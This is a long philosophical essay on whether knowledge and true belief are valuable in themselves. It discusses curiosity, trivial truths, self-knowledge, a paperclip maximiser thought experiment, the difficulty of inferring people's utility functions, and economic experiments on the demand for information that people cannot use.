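No solution to the problem can settle whether knowledge is good for everyone. In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*, Kvanvig points out that whether knowledge is more valuable than true belief is a different question from whether it is valuable. Knowledge and true belief could be equally good in themselves, or knowledge could be better only for agents who want the truth. The argument from Larissa also assumes that knowledge is more valuable than true belief. Kvanvig treats this as a strong presumption but ultimately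 argues against giving knowledge such importance.

### The argument from curiosity

Curiosity, such as people's interest in what killed the dinosaurs, seems to offer more direct evidence that truth is good for its own sake. The argument runs:

1. Curious people want the truth about some questions for its own sake.
2. What people want for its own sake is valuable for its own sake.
3. Curiosity extends to every truth.
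4. So it is good for its own sake to believe any truth.

Critics accept that curious people value some truths for their own sake, but deny that this shows those truths are valuable for their own sake. This is a serious objection. The magazine reader's curiosity about the jar, for example, gives the gambler no reason to share it. A defender can answer that the reader is curious because she has noticed something good about knowing. That may be true, but her curiosity would feel the same if she had not, so the defender needs separate evidence that knowing is good.

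In *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, Grimm (2008) compares curiosity to thirst. When we are dehydrated, quenching our thirst seems good in its own right, apart from what it does for our health. But drinking is good in that way only for someone who is thirsty. If knowledge is like this, it isn't good in itself for an agent with no curiosity.

Grimm's own objection is that curiosity doesn't extend to every truth. Suppose you sit down at a library desk and see a sheet of paper face down. You will probably turn it over. If you did so because you wanted truth as such, you could just as well have counted the motes of dust on the desk, or made new beliefs by joining pairs of old ones with "and". Few people would do either. The paper probably interests you because it might tell you somebody's business, or because somebody might want it back.

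A person can want to know something for its own sake without valuing all knowledge that way. Grimm compares this to reading. Someone may want to read *Don Quixote* for its own sake because it is funny and moving, but it doesn't follow that he sees any value in reading the small print of a Sears catalogue.

Grimm thinks that certain kinds of question arouse curiosity. Some are about why things are one way rather than another, such as why the tide is sometimes high and sometimes low. Others are about what someone is doing. Grimm suspects that interest in what other people are doing comes largely from practical concerns. Academics follow the news of who is moving to which university, but few would follow the same news from Alpha Centauri once the novelty had worn off. Questions about why things are one way rather than another seem to appeal to the intellect alone.

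There is no end of such questions, which may explain why curiosity seems to have no limits. But an endless supply of interesting questions can still leave out many dull ones. (Grimm illustrates this by saying that there are more natural numbers than real numbers, which is the wrong way round. The even numbers make the point more simply, since there are infinitely many of them and they leave out every odd number.)

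### Truths that nobody needs

Dull questions also provide an argument against the value of truth:

1. If believing the truth is good for its own sake, believing any truth is good to some extent.
2. There is nothing good about believing some truths, such as the numbers in the Topeka phone book.
3. So believing the truth is not good for its own sake.

Kvanvig and Michael Lynch reply that learning the phone book is good but not worth the effort, because people have limited time and memory and should use them for other things. To see the value of trivial truths, we should imagine a being who can learn without effort and without using up time or memory. Wrenn quotes Kvanvig's argument that such a being's cognitive ideal would be omniscience, which includes knowing every trivial truth. If omniscience is better than knowing only the important truths, then knowing trivial truths must have some value.

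Grimm finds this hard to believe. Immortality would be dreary if it left us with nothing better to do than count motes of dust. Also, what is good for God may not be good for us. Theologians have traditionally counted simplicity, meaning having no parts, among God's perfections, but it would be a disaster for a human being. So we may learn little about what people gain from trivia by comparing a god who knows everything with one who knows almost everything, and even less about what a paperclip maximiser would gain.

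The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a different objection from Michael DePaul. He argues that if true belief is good for its own sake, two people with the same number of true beliefs should be equally well off epistemically, even if one knows physics and the other knows phone numbers. Critics have answered that true beliefs can all be good without being equally good, and that it isn't clear how to count beliefs. An accuracy score can avoid DePaul's conclusion by giving some questions more weight than others, provided that something justifies the weights.

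A defender can also claim that only interesting truths are good to know in themselves. This excludes the trivial truths in a phone book, but Dutant warns that the claim becomes empty if "interesting" means "good to know". If it means "interesting to the agent", the value of knowledge depends on the agent again, and a paperclip maximiser that finds nothing interesting loses nothing by its ignorance. So the defender needs a standard of interest that applies to every agent. Grimm's questions about why things are one way rather than another are a possible starting point, but Grimm identifies them by what arouses human curiosity.

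For people who share the intuition about the phone book, the argument from trivial truths therefore counts against the claim that every truth is good to believe. It doesn't refute the claim that some knowledge, such as understanding why the tides rise and fall, is good no matter who has it.

### Self-knowledge

Self-knowledge is a more favourable case for the defender, since few people think that it is trivial. Cassam, in *The Value of Self-Knowledge*, nevertheless denies that it has intrinsic value:

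1. Something has intrinsic value only if no more basic good explains its value.
2. Well-being explains the value of self-knowledge.
3. So self-knowledge does not have intrinsic value.

Someone who knows he is a coward can avoid a miserable career in the army, and someone who realises she is unassertive can take a course and change how others treat her. Cassam calls explaining the value of self-knowledge by such benefits the "low road". The "high road" is to explain it by ideals such as authenticity, for which self-knowledge is supposed to be necessary. Cassam replies that a generous person can be true to his character without knowing that he is generous. Self-knowledge may make authenticity easier, but that still makes it a means. Cassam considers it "obscurantism" to insist that self-knowledge is also good in itself, because we already have a perfectly good explanation of its value.

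One of Cassam's critics argues that self-knowledge is valuable in itself, using two thought experiments. In the first, people lose their self-knowledge while everything else, especially their happiness, stays as nearly unchanged as possible. In the second, a happy, distant civilisation with no self-knowledge gains it. The critic holds that the first change would remove something valuable and the second would make the universe better. By contrast, adding or removing iron in a planet's core, with no effect on anyone who lives there, seems to make the universe neither better nor worse.

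This resembles the test of holding everything else fixed, but no utility function is stated, so the person imagining the case has to supply one. The test therefore shows at most that this person values self-knowledge, including other people's, for its own sake, as the announcer at the two doors values its audience's knowledge. The critic largely concedes this, and says that nothing can rationally compel someone with very different values to agree. The test can't show that someone content with the happy, ignorant aliens has made an error.

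The test is also hard to carry out. The critic thinks that part of knowing you are an extravert is being disposed to accept party invitations and not being surprised when you enjoy yourself. If so, removing the knowledge also removes those dispositions, and it is unclear which loss we are judging. Wrenn raises a similar problem with comparing a true belief and a false one "other things being equal". If the two beliefs are equally well justified, something else must differ, such as their causes or the person's other beliefs, so we have to say which things stay fixed.

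Cassam's argument isn't decisive either, because a thing can be good both as a means and in itself, as the answer is for the curious gambler. Even if well-being explains some of the value of self-knowledge, self-knowledge may have further value that well-being doesn't explain. Cassam sees no reason to believe that it does, and the critic's test is an attempt to find this further value. People who feel that something would be missing from the happy aliens' lives have a reason to reject Cassam's view, but others can accept it.

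### What truth is worth in headaches

Asking whether truth is good invites the further question of how good it is. Wrenn tries to measure its value by considering only pointless truths, which are those worth believing for no reason except that they are true. An example is the ratio of Smiths living in Smithville, Tennessee, to Joneses living in Jonesboro, Arkansas. The argument is:

1. If truth were better in itself than some other intrinsic good, there would be a price that everyone ought to be willing to pay for pointless truths, and anyone who refused to pay it would be undervaluing truth.
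2. There is no such price.
3. So truth is not better than any other intrinsic good. It is either the least of them or not one at all.

Someone who won't endure even a moment's headache to learn the Smith–Jones ratio doesn't seem to be making a mistake. Wrenn contrasts this with someone who would let the *Mona Lisa* perish for one more bite of chocolate cake, who does seem to be weighing beauty against pleasure wrongly.

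A defender might reply that truth is a different kind of good, which we can't compare with headaches or paintings. But some comparisons are easy. If a genie offered to tell Wrenn how many blades of grass are in his yard, but would destroy every trace of the *Mona Lisa* in return, Wrenn should obviously decline.

Wrenn then argues that truth is not an intrinsic good. If each pointless truth had some value, enough of them should be worth a ten-minute headache. But Wrenn thinks even a billion such truths would not oblige anyone to accept the headache, and the best explanation, in Wrenn's view, is that each is worth nothing.

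Another explanation is that each new truth adds less value than the one before. If the first is worth half a unit, the second a quarter and so on, no finite number of them will add up to a full unit. Wrenn dismisses this because he thinks the intrinsic value of one true belief shouldn't depend on how many others a person has. But by Moore's principle of organic unities, the value of the collection could level off even if each truth on its own were equally good. Wrenn's explanation is simpler, but the alternative is less strange than he suggests.

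An agent that maximises expected utility will accept some risk to learn a truth if it values learning that truth at all. Suppose learning a pointless truth adds 0.001 to its utility and a headache takes away 10. The agent should then accept any risk of a headache below one in 10,000 to learn the truth. If the truth adds less utility, the acceptable risk is smaller, but it stays above zero as long as the truth adds any. An agent that values a truth but would not run even the slightest risk to learn it can't be maximising expected utility.

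Wrenn allows people to differ in how much discomfort they would accept for a new pointless truth. One person might accept three seconds of mild discomfort and another three minutes, and neither would be wrong. We should expect this if the value of a pointless truth depends on each person's utility function. A defender of objective value has to say either that one of them is mistaken or that the objective value is too slight or too vague to determine how much discomfort the truth is worth.

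The intuition that omniscience is better than knowing only the important truths still counts against Wrenn, who offers three explanations of why people might have it even if truth were worthless in itself:

- Caring about truth for its own sake may be good for us, because it leads to useful discoveries and enjoyable inquiries.
- True beliefs often accompany success, so we may come to like them by association, as people come to like a product that advertisers show beside pleasant pictures.
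- Aiming at truth may be part of what it is to have beliefs, as aiming at checkmate is part of playing chess. Checkmate seems good in itself to someone in the middle of a game, though it isn't.

These explanations weaken the evidence from intuition, but Wrenn admits that the one about association is conjectural. If such explanations were enough to discredit a value, they would also threaten others. John Stuart Mill used one to explain why people value virtue for its own sake, but it did not oblige people who think virtue is good in itself to change their minds.

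Wrenn's argument is also about true belief, and knowledge might have a stronger claim to being valuable in itself. Wrenn sees nothing wrong with preferring to know two pointless truths over merely believing three hundred. But knowledge would have to pass the same test, and it is hard to name a headache that everyone ought to accept to know the Smith–Jones ratio. The test is difficult to apply to other knowledge, such as an understanding of one's own life or of the origin of the universe, because that knowledge is seldom pointless in Wrenn's sense.

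### Does the paperclip maximiser make a mistake?

Suppose the paperclip maximiser could learn a truth that wouldn't help it make paperclips, and learning it would take no time, memory or metal. The maximiser would be indifferent to learning it. If knowledge is good whoever has it, and if being indifferent to something good is a mistake, the maximiser would be making a mistake.

A doctor who never counts the grains of sand in a jar can say that she had more important things to do. The maximiser doesn't have this excuse when it can learn a truth without giving anything up. Even if learning the truth meant making one fewer paperclip, a defender of objective value might well think that the paperclip was worth less than the knowledge.

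A defender could accept that the maximiser is mistaken. Its mistake would be like that of the person who prefers the cake to the *Mona Lisa*. It would not be an error of logic or arithmetic, since the maximiser's preferences are consistent and it predicts the effects of its actions correctly. But it is hard to say what could show the maximiser its error, since it has no curiosity and doesn't share the intuitions a defender would appeal to.

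The defender could instead deny that indifference to something good is always a mistake. Cassam's critic agrees that the universe would be better, other things being equal, if a paperclip maximiser gained self-knowledge. But the critic is inclined to say only that an agent should pursue self-knowledge *if* it aims to make the universe better. The maximiser has no such aim, so the goodness of self-knowledge would give it no reason to seek it. The defender then doesn't have to say that the maximiser is mistaken, but must accept that some agents may properly ignore a value that was supposed to hold for everyone.

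Another answer is that human responses fix the meaning of "valuable", perhaps as human eyesight fixes the meaning of "red". On this view, a paperclip maximiser's different preferences don't change what is valuable, just as a creature's different eyes don't change the colour of a tomato. But the maximiser might have its own word for whatever paperclip maximisers respond to as humans respond to valuable things, and that word would not apply to knowledge for its own sake. Humans and the maximiser could then agree on every fact and still want different things.

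Finally, the defender could limit the claim to human beings. Grimm reports that Lynch prefers to call believing the truth part of a flourishing human life rather than intrinsically good. On this view, a person with no interest in the truth lives less well, even if she never notices. The view implies no fault in the maximiser, which is not human, but a defender who adopts it gives up the claim that knowledge is good for every agent.

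The maximiser's case is easier to explain if value depends on an agent's utility function. On this view, the maximiser makes a mistake if it ignores a truth that could help it make paperclips, but not if it ignores other truths. The view can also explain why the happy, ignorant aliens trouble some people, since a human utility function can give weight to what others know. A person with such a utility function would prefer the maximiser to be well informed, just as the maximiser would prefer that person to be made into paperclips, but neither preference shows what is good for everyone.

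Someone who loses her curiosity after an illness is a harder case for theories that base value on what an agent wants. Her friends may feel that she is missing something, and she may have thought so too before she fell ill. Her ignorance is a loss judged by what she wanted then, but not by what she wants now.

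## Why the question is hard to apply to people

We can tell whether a paperclip maximiser values knowledge in itself by reading its utility function. People don't have a utility function we can read, so we have to infer what they want from what they choose and say.

### What a person's utility function would be

In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that numbers could measure how strongly people want things. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8. The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains how John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered this doubt in 1944 by considering choices between lotteries.

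Suppose Ruth often reads about medieval kings. We give utility 0 to an evening with nothing to read and utility 1 to a weekend away. We then offer her a choice between an evening with a book about a king and a lottery ticket. If the ticket wins, she gets the weekend away, and if it loses, she gets an evening with nothing to read. If she is indifferent between the book and the ticket when the ticket has a one-in-five chance of winning, the evening with the book has utility 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 that the Celsius scale gives to the freezing and boiling points of water, but once we have chosen them, her preferences determine the 0.2.

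Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this method works for anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B in her eyes, and another is worse.
- Independence: if she likes A at least as much as B, she also likes a chance of A (with C otherwise) at least as much as the same chance of B (with C otherwise).

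The textbook adds a fifth axiom, that she cares only about a lottery's final probabilities, not how many stages it has. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, they rank all her options by the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives computer-checkable proofs of both results.

A person's utility function is therefore at best a summary of her preferences. Ruth needn't have the number 0.2 in her head. As *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains, the theorem shows only that if someone satisfies the axioms, we can represent her as having such numbers.

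### Axioms that people break

The textbook uses an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Maurice would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him. He would choose staying home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over staying home because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. No utility function fits these choices, since home would need a higher number than Rome, Rome a higher number than the mountains, and the mountains a higher number than home.

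Someone could have the same kind of circular preferences about knowledge. Suppose a patient would rather hear nothing than his full diagnosis, because the diagnosis frightens him. But he would rather hear a hint than nothing, because refusing even a hint would be cowardly, and he would rather hear the full diagnosis than a hint, because a hint would leave him wondering. Knowledge then has negative value for him if we compare the full diagnosis directly with hearing nothing, but positive value if we compare them by way of the hint, and until his preferences change, there is no fact about which comparison is right.

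People also break the other axioms. The pattern of choices between 3,000 and 4,000 that Dillenberger studied violates independence. If getting nothing has utility 0, preferring a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 requires u(3,000) to be greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). Preferring a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000 requires the opposite, because both probabilities are a quarter of those in the first choice. Someone who wants to know a pointless truth, but wouldn't run any risk of a headache to learn it, however small, violates continuity. The anxious student who hates to hear her marks one question at a time violates the axiom about stages.

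Completeness may be the hardest axiom for people to satisfy. The textbook gives the example of someone who wants peace in Syria and also wants to be able to play the piano. Von Neumann's method requires her to compare peace to a lottery with a 1/4 chance of peace and a 3/4 chance of being able to play the piano. Few people already have a preference between the two.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

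People without a ready preference may form one on the spot, and irrelevant details can affect it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites several experiments. In one, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. In another, the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. A third, by Slovic and Tversky, concerned a choice much like the one between 3,000 and 4,000. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

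The textbook points out that offering someone a choice changes her beliefs, because she learns that she has the choice. This further complicates questions about knowledge. Suppose Ruth has never wondered how a certain king died, and a friend offers to tell her. The offer makes her think about the question, and perhaps suggests that the answer is a good one. If she says yes, she wants to know now, but the offer may have created that desire, so her answer doesn't show that she wanted to know before.

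### Three utility functions for one reader

Now suppose that Ruth's choices are perfectly consistent. She will pay up to £4 for a book about a medieval king, and never contradicts herself. When she reads such a book, she learns about the king, enjoys the reading and has something to talk about at dinner. Let k, e and t each be 1 if she gets the knowledge, the enjoyment and the topic of conversation, and 0 if she doesn't. At least three utility functions fit what she does:

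- money + 4k, which gives knowledge intrinsic value;
- money + 4e, which makes knowledge at most a by-product of enjoyable reading;
- money + 4t, which makes knowledge a means to conversation.

Each of them predicts that she will buy the book at £3 and leave it at £5.

This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof that the utility function is unique, because the proof is about preferences over every possible outcome, including one in which Ruth knows how the king died and got no enjoyment from finding out. We can't learn her preferences about that outcome from her choices between books and money, because the three benefits always arrive together.

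Mixtures of the three functions also fit her choices. If her utility is money + ak + be + ct, we can infer only that a + b + c = 4. We could learn more about the weights by making her more unusual offers. Suppose she would pay £3 for a dull encyclopedia entry with the same facts, so that a + c = 3, and £2 for the book if she had to promise never to mention it, so that a + b = 2. Then knowledge is worth 1 to her in itself (a), enjoyment is worth 1 (b), and conversation is worth 2 (c).

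That calculation assumes the three values can be added together. If Ruth values only knowledge she enjoyed acquiring, her utility is money + 4ke. She would then pay nothing for the dull entry or for an enjoyable novel about an invented king. If we used subtraction, we would attribute all 4 units to enjoyment and the same 4 to knowledge, although the book is worth only 4 in total.

Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour have the same difficulty. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey two fields that do this, one in economics and one in machine learning. A basic problem in both, they write, is that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives an example in which a learner estimates someone's utility function from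 their observed preferences. The estimate differs from the true function but produces the same preferences.

### Giving utility 1 to whatever she does

Some people object that it is too easy to find a utility function for Ruth. We can give utility 1 to whatever she does at each moment and 0 to everything else she might have done. She then maximises her utility however she behaves. We can find a utility function for Maurice in a similar way, by treating "staying at home after turning down the mountains" and "staying at home after turning down Rome" as different outcomes. If every possible behaviour fits some utility function, we seem to learn nothing about Ruth by finding one that fits hers.

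The usual reply is that we can't write this function down until we know what she did, so it predicts nothing. But if Ruth is about to choose between an informative book and a more enjoyable one, the knowledge function predicts that she will take the first and the enjoyment function predicts the second, so her choice will be evidence against one of them. The knowledge function is also much simpler than a list of everything she does, because one short rule covers thousands of choices, while the list grows with each one.

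Researchers use both standards in practice. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) considers 526 candidate utility functions for people's social preferences, generated by switching 17 features on or off, such as whether losses count differently from gains. It compares them by information criteria, which favour functions that fit the data and penalise complexity. Rawat and Rust describe research that inferred Danish drivers' preferences from their behaviour under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The researchers then used those preferences to predict the effects of lower taxes, which they could not have done from a record of past purchases alone.

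However, Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity alone isn't enough to identify what a person wants. They treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns: a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how she turns her wants into actions, mistakes included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Ruth may want knowledge and be good at getting it, or she may want ignorance and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would achieve it. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the signs of the reward function and the planner.

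The function that gives utility 1 to whatever Ruth does is also among the simplest explanations, if we already know what she would do in every situation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and this one contains hardly anything else. Predictions rule out the version that we write down after each choice, but not this one, because it was built from a complete list of what she would do.

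Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must already share some of these, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Such assumptions let us dismiss the idea that Ruth reads history because she hates knowledge, but they don't help us decide whether she wants knowledge, enjoyment or conversation, because a reasonably competent person could want any of them.

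### Means that become ends

Even if we knew that Ruth wants knowledge for itself, the desire's evolutionary origin might make us suspect that it is really about something else. The Alignment Forum's entry on terminal values lists curiosity among the desires that evolved because they helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce. But people who look up how a king died are rarely trying to have more descendants, and they would still want to know if they were sure that the answer would do nothing for their descendants.

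People are curious because curiosity was useful in the past, but that doesn't make knowledge a means for those who are curious now. A person can also come to want knowledge for itself after first wanting it as a means. Ruth, for example, may have begun reading history to pass an exam and kept reading after she passed because she had come to want the knowledge for itself. There may have been no particular day when this changed.

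Some people try to bring about such a change on purpose. In the blog post *Beliefs are for True Things*, Neel Nanda recommends adopting "fake" terminal values, which are means that a person treats as ends to avoid neglecting them. His examples include looking after one's mental health and seeking the truth. People tend to pursue a means only when they can see how it will help, and they often can't see in advance how a true belief will help. In particular, they can't work out the value of answering a question that hasn't occurred to them. Nanda says he was slow to take the coronavirus seriously, even though people he respected were alarmed, because it never felt as if there was a question to ask.

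A numerical example shows why the advice could work. Suppose someone could face ten unwelcome questions. Facing each one lowers his utility by 0.5 because it is uncomfortable, and one of the answers, though he can't tell which, would spare him a loss of 10. Each question is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, so an agent that calculated correctly would face them all. A person who feels the discomfort but overlooks the one-in-ten chance would face none. If he treats truth as an end, he will face all ten and come out 5 ahead, but this policy helps him only because he estimates the value of information badly.

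Nanda concedes that false beliefs are often useful, as when overconfidence keeps someone working on a project. He thinks making exceptions for them would weaken the habit of seeking the truth, so he tries to keep the accurate belief and motivate himself as though he believed something more encouraging.

It is hard to tell a fake terminal value, which someone treats as an end only for its benefits, from a real one by watching what the person does. Nanda says that a fake one has to be something he would sometimes give up other ends for, but a person who valued truth for itself would also do that. We could tell the two apart by offering a comforting falsehood, guaranteed never to do harm or weaken any good habit. Someone for whom truth is a fake terminal value should accept it, while someone who values truth for itself has a reason to refuse. If Nanda found that he wanted to refuse, his fake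 terminal value would have become a real one.

### Reasons for seeking the truth

People who want the truth for different reasons tend to ask different questions, so their questions are some evidence of their reasons. Yudkowsky's *Why Truth?* discusses three reasons: usefulness, curiosity and moral duty.

Someone who seeks truth for its usefulness prioritises the questions whose answers have the highest value of information. If she wants chocolate milk, she wants to know whether the nearest shop sells it. A curious person prioritises whatever she finds most intriguing, and may prefer a hard question to an easy one because it is more fun. Someone who thinks that seeking truth is a duty follows her ideals about which truths are important. She is also more likely to think that other people ought to seek those truths, and to criticise those who don't.

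People's reasons for seeking knowledge also affect how carefully they check their answers. If an engineer has a false belief about aerodynamics, her aeroplane may crash. Curiosity provides no such check, and Yudkowsky observes that it may fade once the mystery is gone, before the person has verified the answer. For much of human history, he says, campfire stories about gods and heroes satisfied curiosity just as well as the truth.

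This makes it less clear what a curious person wants. If an invented story about the king's death would satisfy Ruth, and she wouldn't mind discovering later that it was invented, she wanted an answer and didn't much care whether it was true. If the discovery would disappoint her, she wanted the truth but was careless about getting it. In both cases, she would behave the same way until she found out the story was invented.

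Readers who commented on the essay added other reasons, including winning arguments, getting good grades and becoming more cultured. Most people probably have several reasons. Yudkowsky says his principles and his plans may both give him reasons to seek the truth, but he considers curiosity the most fundamental.

Two people can also make the same choices for different reasons. One may read about a massacre because she is curious, and another because she feels she owes it to the victims. If they ranked every book in the same order, they would have the same utility function over books, and it would leave out the difference in their reasons, which matters to them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture much of the meaning of human values.

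### Preferences about what one knows

In *Preferences over non-rewards*, Stuart Armstrong describes a religious believer who wants to go on believing and flinches away from certain sceptical arguments, but is sure that his deity would protect him from doubt if he ever looked into them. He will say no if we ask whether he wants to doubt his deity, and yes if we ask whether he wants to learn the truth. But his faith is mistaken, so he can't learn the truth without coming to doubt his deity.

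The believer's two answers are consistent from his own point of view. He thinks his faith is true, so he expects learning the truth to strengthen it. His answers therefore don't tell us whether he would choose faith or truth if he had to give one up. We could ask what he would want if his deity didn't exist, but he may refuse to consider it. His habit of avoiding sceptical arguments is better evidence, since he would have less reason to avoid them if he were as sure as he claims.

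Armstrong has a mild preference for other people to have accurate information. He also gives everyday examples. People watching a murder mystery usually don't want to know who the killer is at the start, and people playing games of hidden information don't want to see everything that is hidden. Many people enjoy watching a match live, but few watch an old one when they already know the result.

A hedonist, who thinks that people ultimately want only pleasure, can say that these people's ignorance is only a means to enjoyment, as it is for the crime-novel reader who likes the suspense. Armstrong replies that he has preferences that don't reduce to pleasure. He also points out that even if people wanted only pleasure, anyone who tried to maximize their pleasure would have to control what they knew.

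The second answer is correct, but a hedonist can accept it. It shows that a good description of these people's preferences has to mention what they know, but they could still value knowledge and ignorance only as means. The first answer contradicts hedonism, but it relies on Armstrong's judgement of his own preferences.

### Pills for feeling and pills for knowledge

Imagined cases can help where ordinary choices don't, because they can separate things that normally come together. We can use them to try to apply the test of holding everything else fixed to someone with no stated utility function. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who argued that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he wouldn't take them. When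 Stock replied that they would be much more fun than doing the scientific work, Yudkowsky agreed and said that for that reason he would make sure never to take them.

We can make Ruth similar offers. The table gives the value of each one under her three possible utility functions.

| Offer | Wants knowledge | Wants enjoyment | Wants conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A pill that gives the feeling of finding out, but no knowledge | 0 | 4 | 0 |
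| A pill that gives the knowledge, but no feeling | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The knowledge pill, with a promise never to mention what she learns | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If Ruth would turn down the feeling pill but pay for the knowledge pill even with the promise, neither enjoyment nor conversation can be all she wants. If she would take the feeling pill and see no point in the knowledge pill, she probably wants the experience of learning more than the knowledge. She might also want both pills, which would suggest she values knowledge and enjoyment separately.

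Many people say they would refuse the feeling pill or something like it. According to a Prindle Institute essay on artificial happiness, the philosopher Robert Nozick held that people distinguish between doing something and having the experience of doing it, and want their happiness to come from real accomplishments.

In *This may be a minor nit, but… is this forum collectively anti-orgasmium*, a hedonist objects that Yudkowsky makes scientific discovery a terminal value "just because he can". The hedonist compares him to someone with a fatal disease who refuses antibiotics to keep her body natural, and calls her choice misguided but not wrong. If "misguided" means that the choice leads to less happiness, Yudkowsky has already agreed that the pill would be more fun. To show that he is mistaken, the hedonist has to explain why happiness is the only thing he should want.

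But a refusal doesn't prove that someone values knowledge for itself. Ruth might worry that the pill is addictive, or doubt that it would work as promised. She might dislike the idea of being a person who takes such pills. The thought of living with an illusion might upset her now, even though the illusion wouldn't once she had taken the pill. A hedonist could then say that she refused because of a present feeling. We can tell her to assume that the pill is safe and that she will forget having taken it, but we can't be sure that her reaction takes these assumptions into account.

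Ruth's choice may also depend on how the pill works. If it makes her falsely believe she knows how the king died, she may refuse it because she hates being deceived, even if she has no wish to learn about kings. A better version would give her the pleasure while leaving her aware that she had learned nothing. Similarly, she may refuse the knowledge pill because she values working things out for herself, like the puzzle-solver at the two doors, and thinks the pill would spoil this.

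A clear answer about one king also might not apply to other subjects. Ruth might refuse to trade her knowledge of history for a pleasant feeling but happily trade her knowledge of tax law for one.

Finally, her answer is only a prediction about what she would do, and according to the Alignment Forum's entry, people can't fully discover their terminal values by introspection. Asking her in several ways, on different days and in a different order, would show whether her answer is stable. If it changes, she may not have had a settled preference. Even a stable answer costs her nothing, whereas people in laboratory experiments have paid real money for information they couldn't use.

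## Experiments on information that people cannot use

Economists have tested whether people value information apart from its usefulness by designing experiments in which nobody can use it. The experimenter fixes a prize before participants decide what to learn, gives them no later choice that could depend on the information, and tells everyone the result at the end. Before then, participants choose what to find out and sometimes pay for it. Someone who cared only about the prize would be indifferent between the options and would pay nothing for any of them.

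### A die under a cup

*Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* (Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond, 2023) reports three laboratory experiments with 1,182 participants in total. In the first, 700 people each received a numbered raffle ticket. An experimenter rolled a ten-sided die and covered it with a cup before anyone could see the result. Participants won $10 if the die and the last digit of their ticket were both odd or both even, so each had a 50% chance of winning. About 30 minutes later, someone would lift the cup.

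A computer had the result and could show the participant a red or black ball as a clue. Each participant saw what chance of winning each color would imply, then chose between two kinds of clue. They then said how many cents, from 1 to 50, they would have to be paid to accept the option they liked less.

One kind of clue, which economists call positively skewed, gave half of the winners the conclusive good news that they had won and lowered everyone else's chance of winning to 1/3. Another, called negatively skewed, gave half of the losers the conclusive bad news that they had lost and raised everyone else's chance to 2/3. A different group of participants faced each choice in the table. The premium is the average payment participants needed to give up the first option, counted as negative for those who preferred the second.

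| First option or second option | Participants | Chose the first | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer or no clue | 79 | 70% | 7.6 cents |
| Conclusive good news or no clue | 75 | 87% | 24.2 cents |
| Conclusive bad news or no clue | 57 | 72% | 11.3 cents |
| Clue correct 79% of the time or no clue | 63 | 81% | 16.3 cents |
| Conclusive good news or conclusive bad news | 78 | 79% | 20.5 cents |

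Ordinary expected utility predicts indifference in every row. A desire for accurate credences does not explain the results any better. By the Brier score, each of the three partial clues is worth about 0.08 and the full answer 0.25, so an agent with that desire would be indifferent between good-news and bad-news clues and would value the full answer most.

### Early news and late news

Most people want the answer early. In a second experiment by Masatlioglu and colleagues, 250 people each faced several choices, and 78% preferred getting the full answer immediately to getting no clue.

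People also want early news about something unpleasant. Falk and Zimmermann (2016), in *Beliefs and Utility*, told participants that they might receive 30 painful electric shocks 15 minutes later, depending on the colors of cards in five sealed envelopes they had picked. Of the 92 people who could see the cards either immediately or 12 minutes later, 76% chose to see them immediately. The shocks mattered to people, since a separate group of 25 asked for €8.30 on average to undergo them.

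These majorities fit Kreps and Porteus's model if its function h is convex. They contradict a model by Brunnermeier and Parker, in which people choose pleasant beliefs and put off any news that would take them away. They also contradict Dillenberger's assumption that the timing of news doesn't matter if it comes all at once. A different function, such as a concave h, would fit the minority who prefer to wait.

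Falk and Zimmermann also varied the odds. Some people would receive the shocks only if all five cards were red (a probability of 1/252), and others if at least one card was red (251/252). More than 73% of each group chose early news, as they did at even odds. This counts against one version of a model by Epstein, in which people want early news when the good outcome is likely and late news when the bad outcome is likely. However, each group had only about 30 people.

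The way an experimenter presents uncertainty can change whether people prefer early or late news. Nielsen (2020), in *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, offered some people clues about an outcome and offered others a compound lottery, a gamble whose prizes are further gambles. People offered clues preferred early news and paid to get it, while those offered the lottery preferred late news and paid to avoid information. A model in which only the timing of beliefs matters can't explain this difference if the beliefs are the same in both treatments.

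*Timing and skewness of information revelation* (Diecidue, Langer and colleagues) tested whether the difference arises because people are eager to learn outcomes that are already fixed but in no hurry for chance events to happen, and ruled this out.

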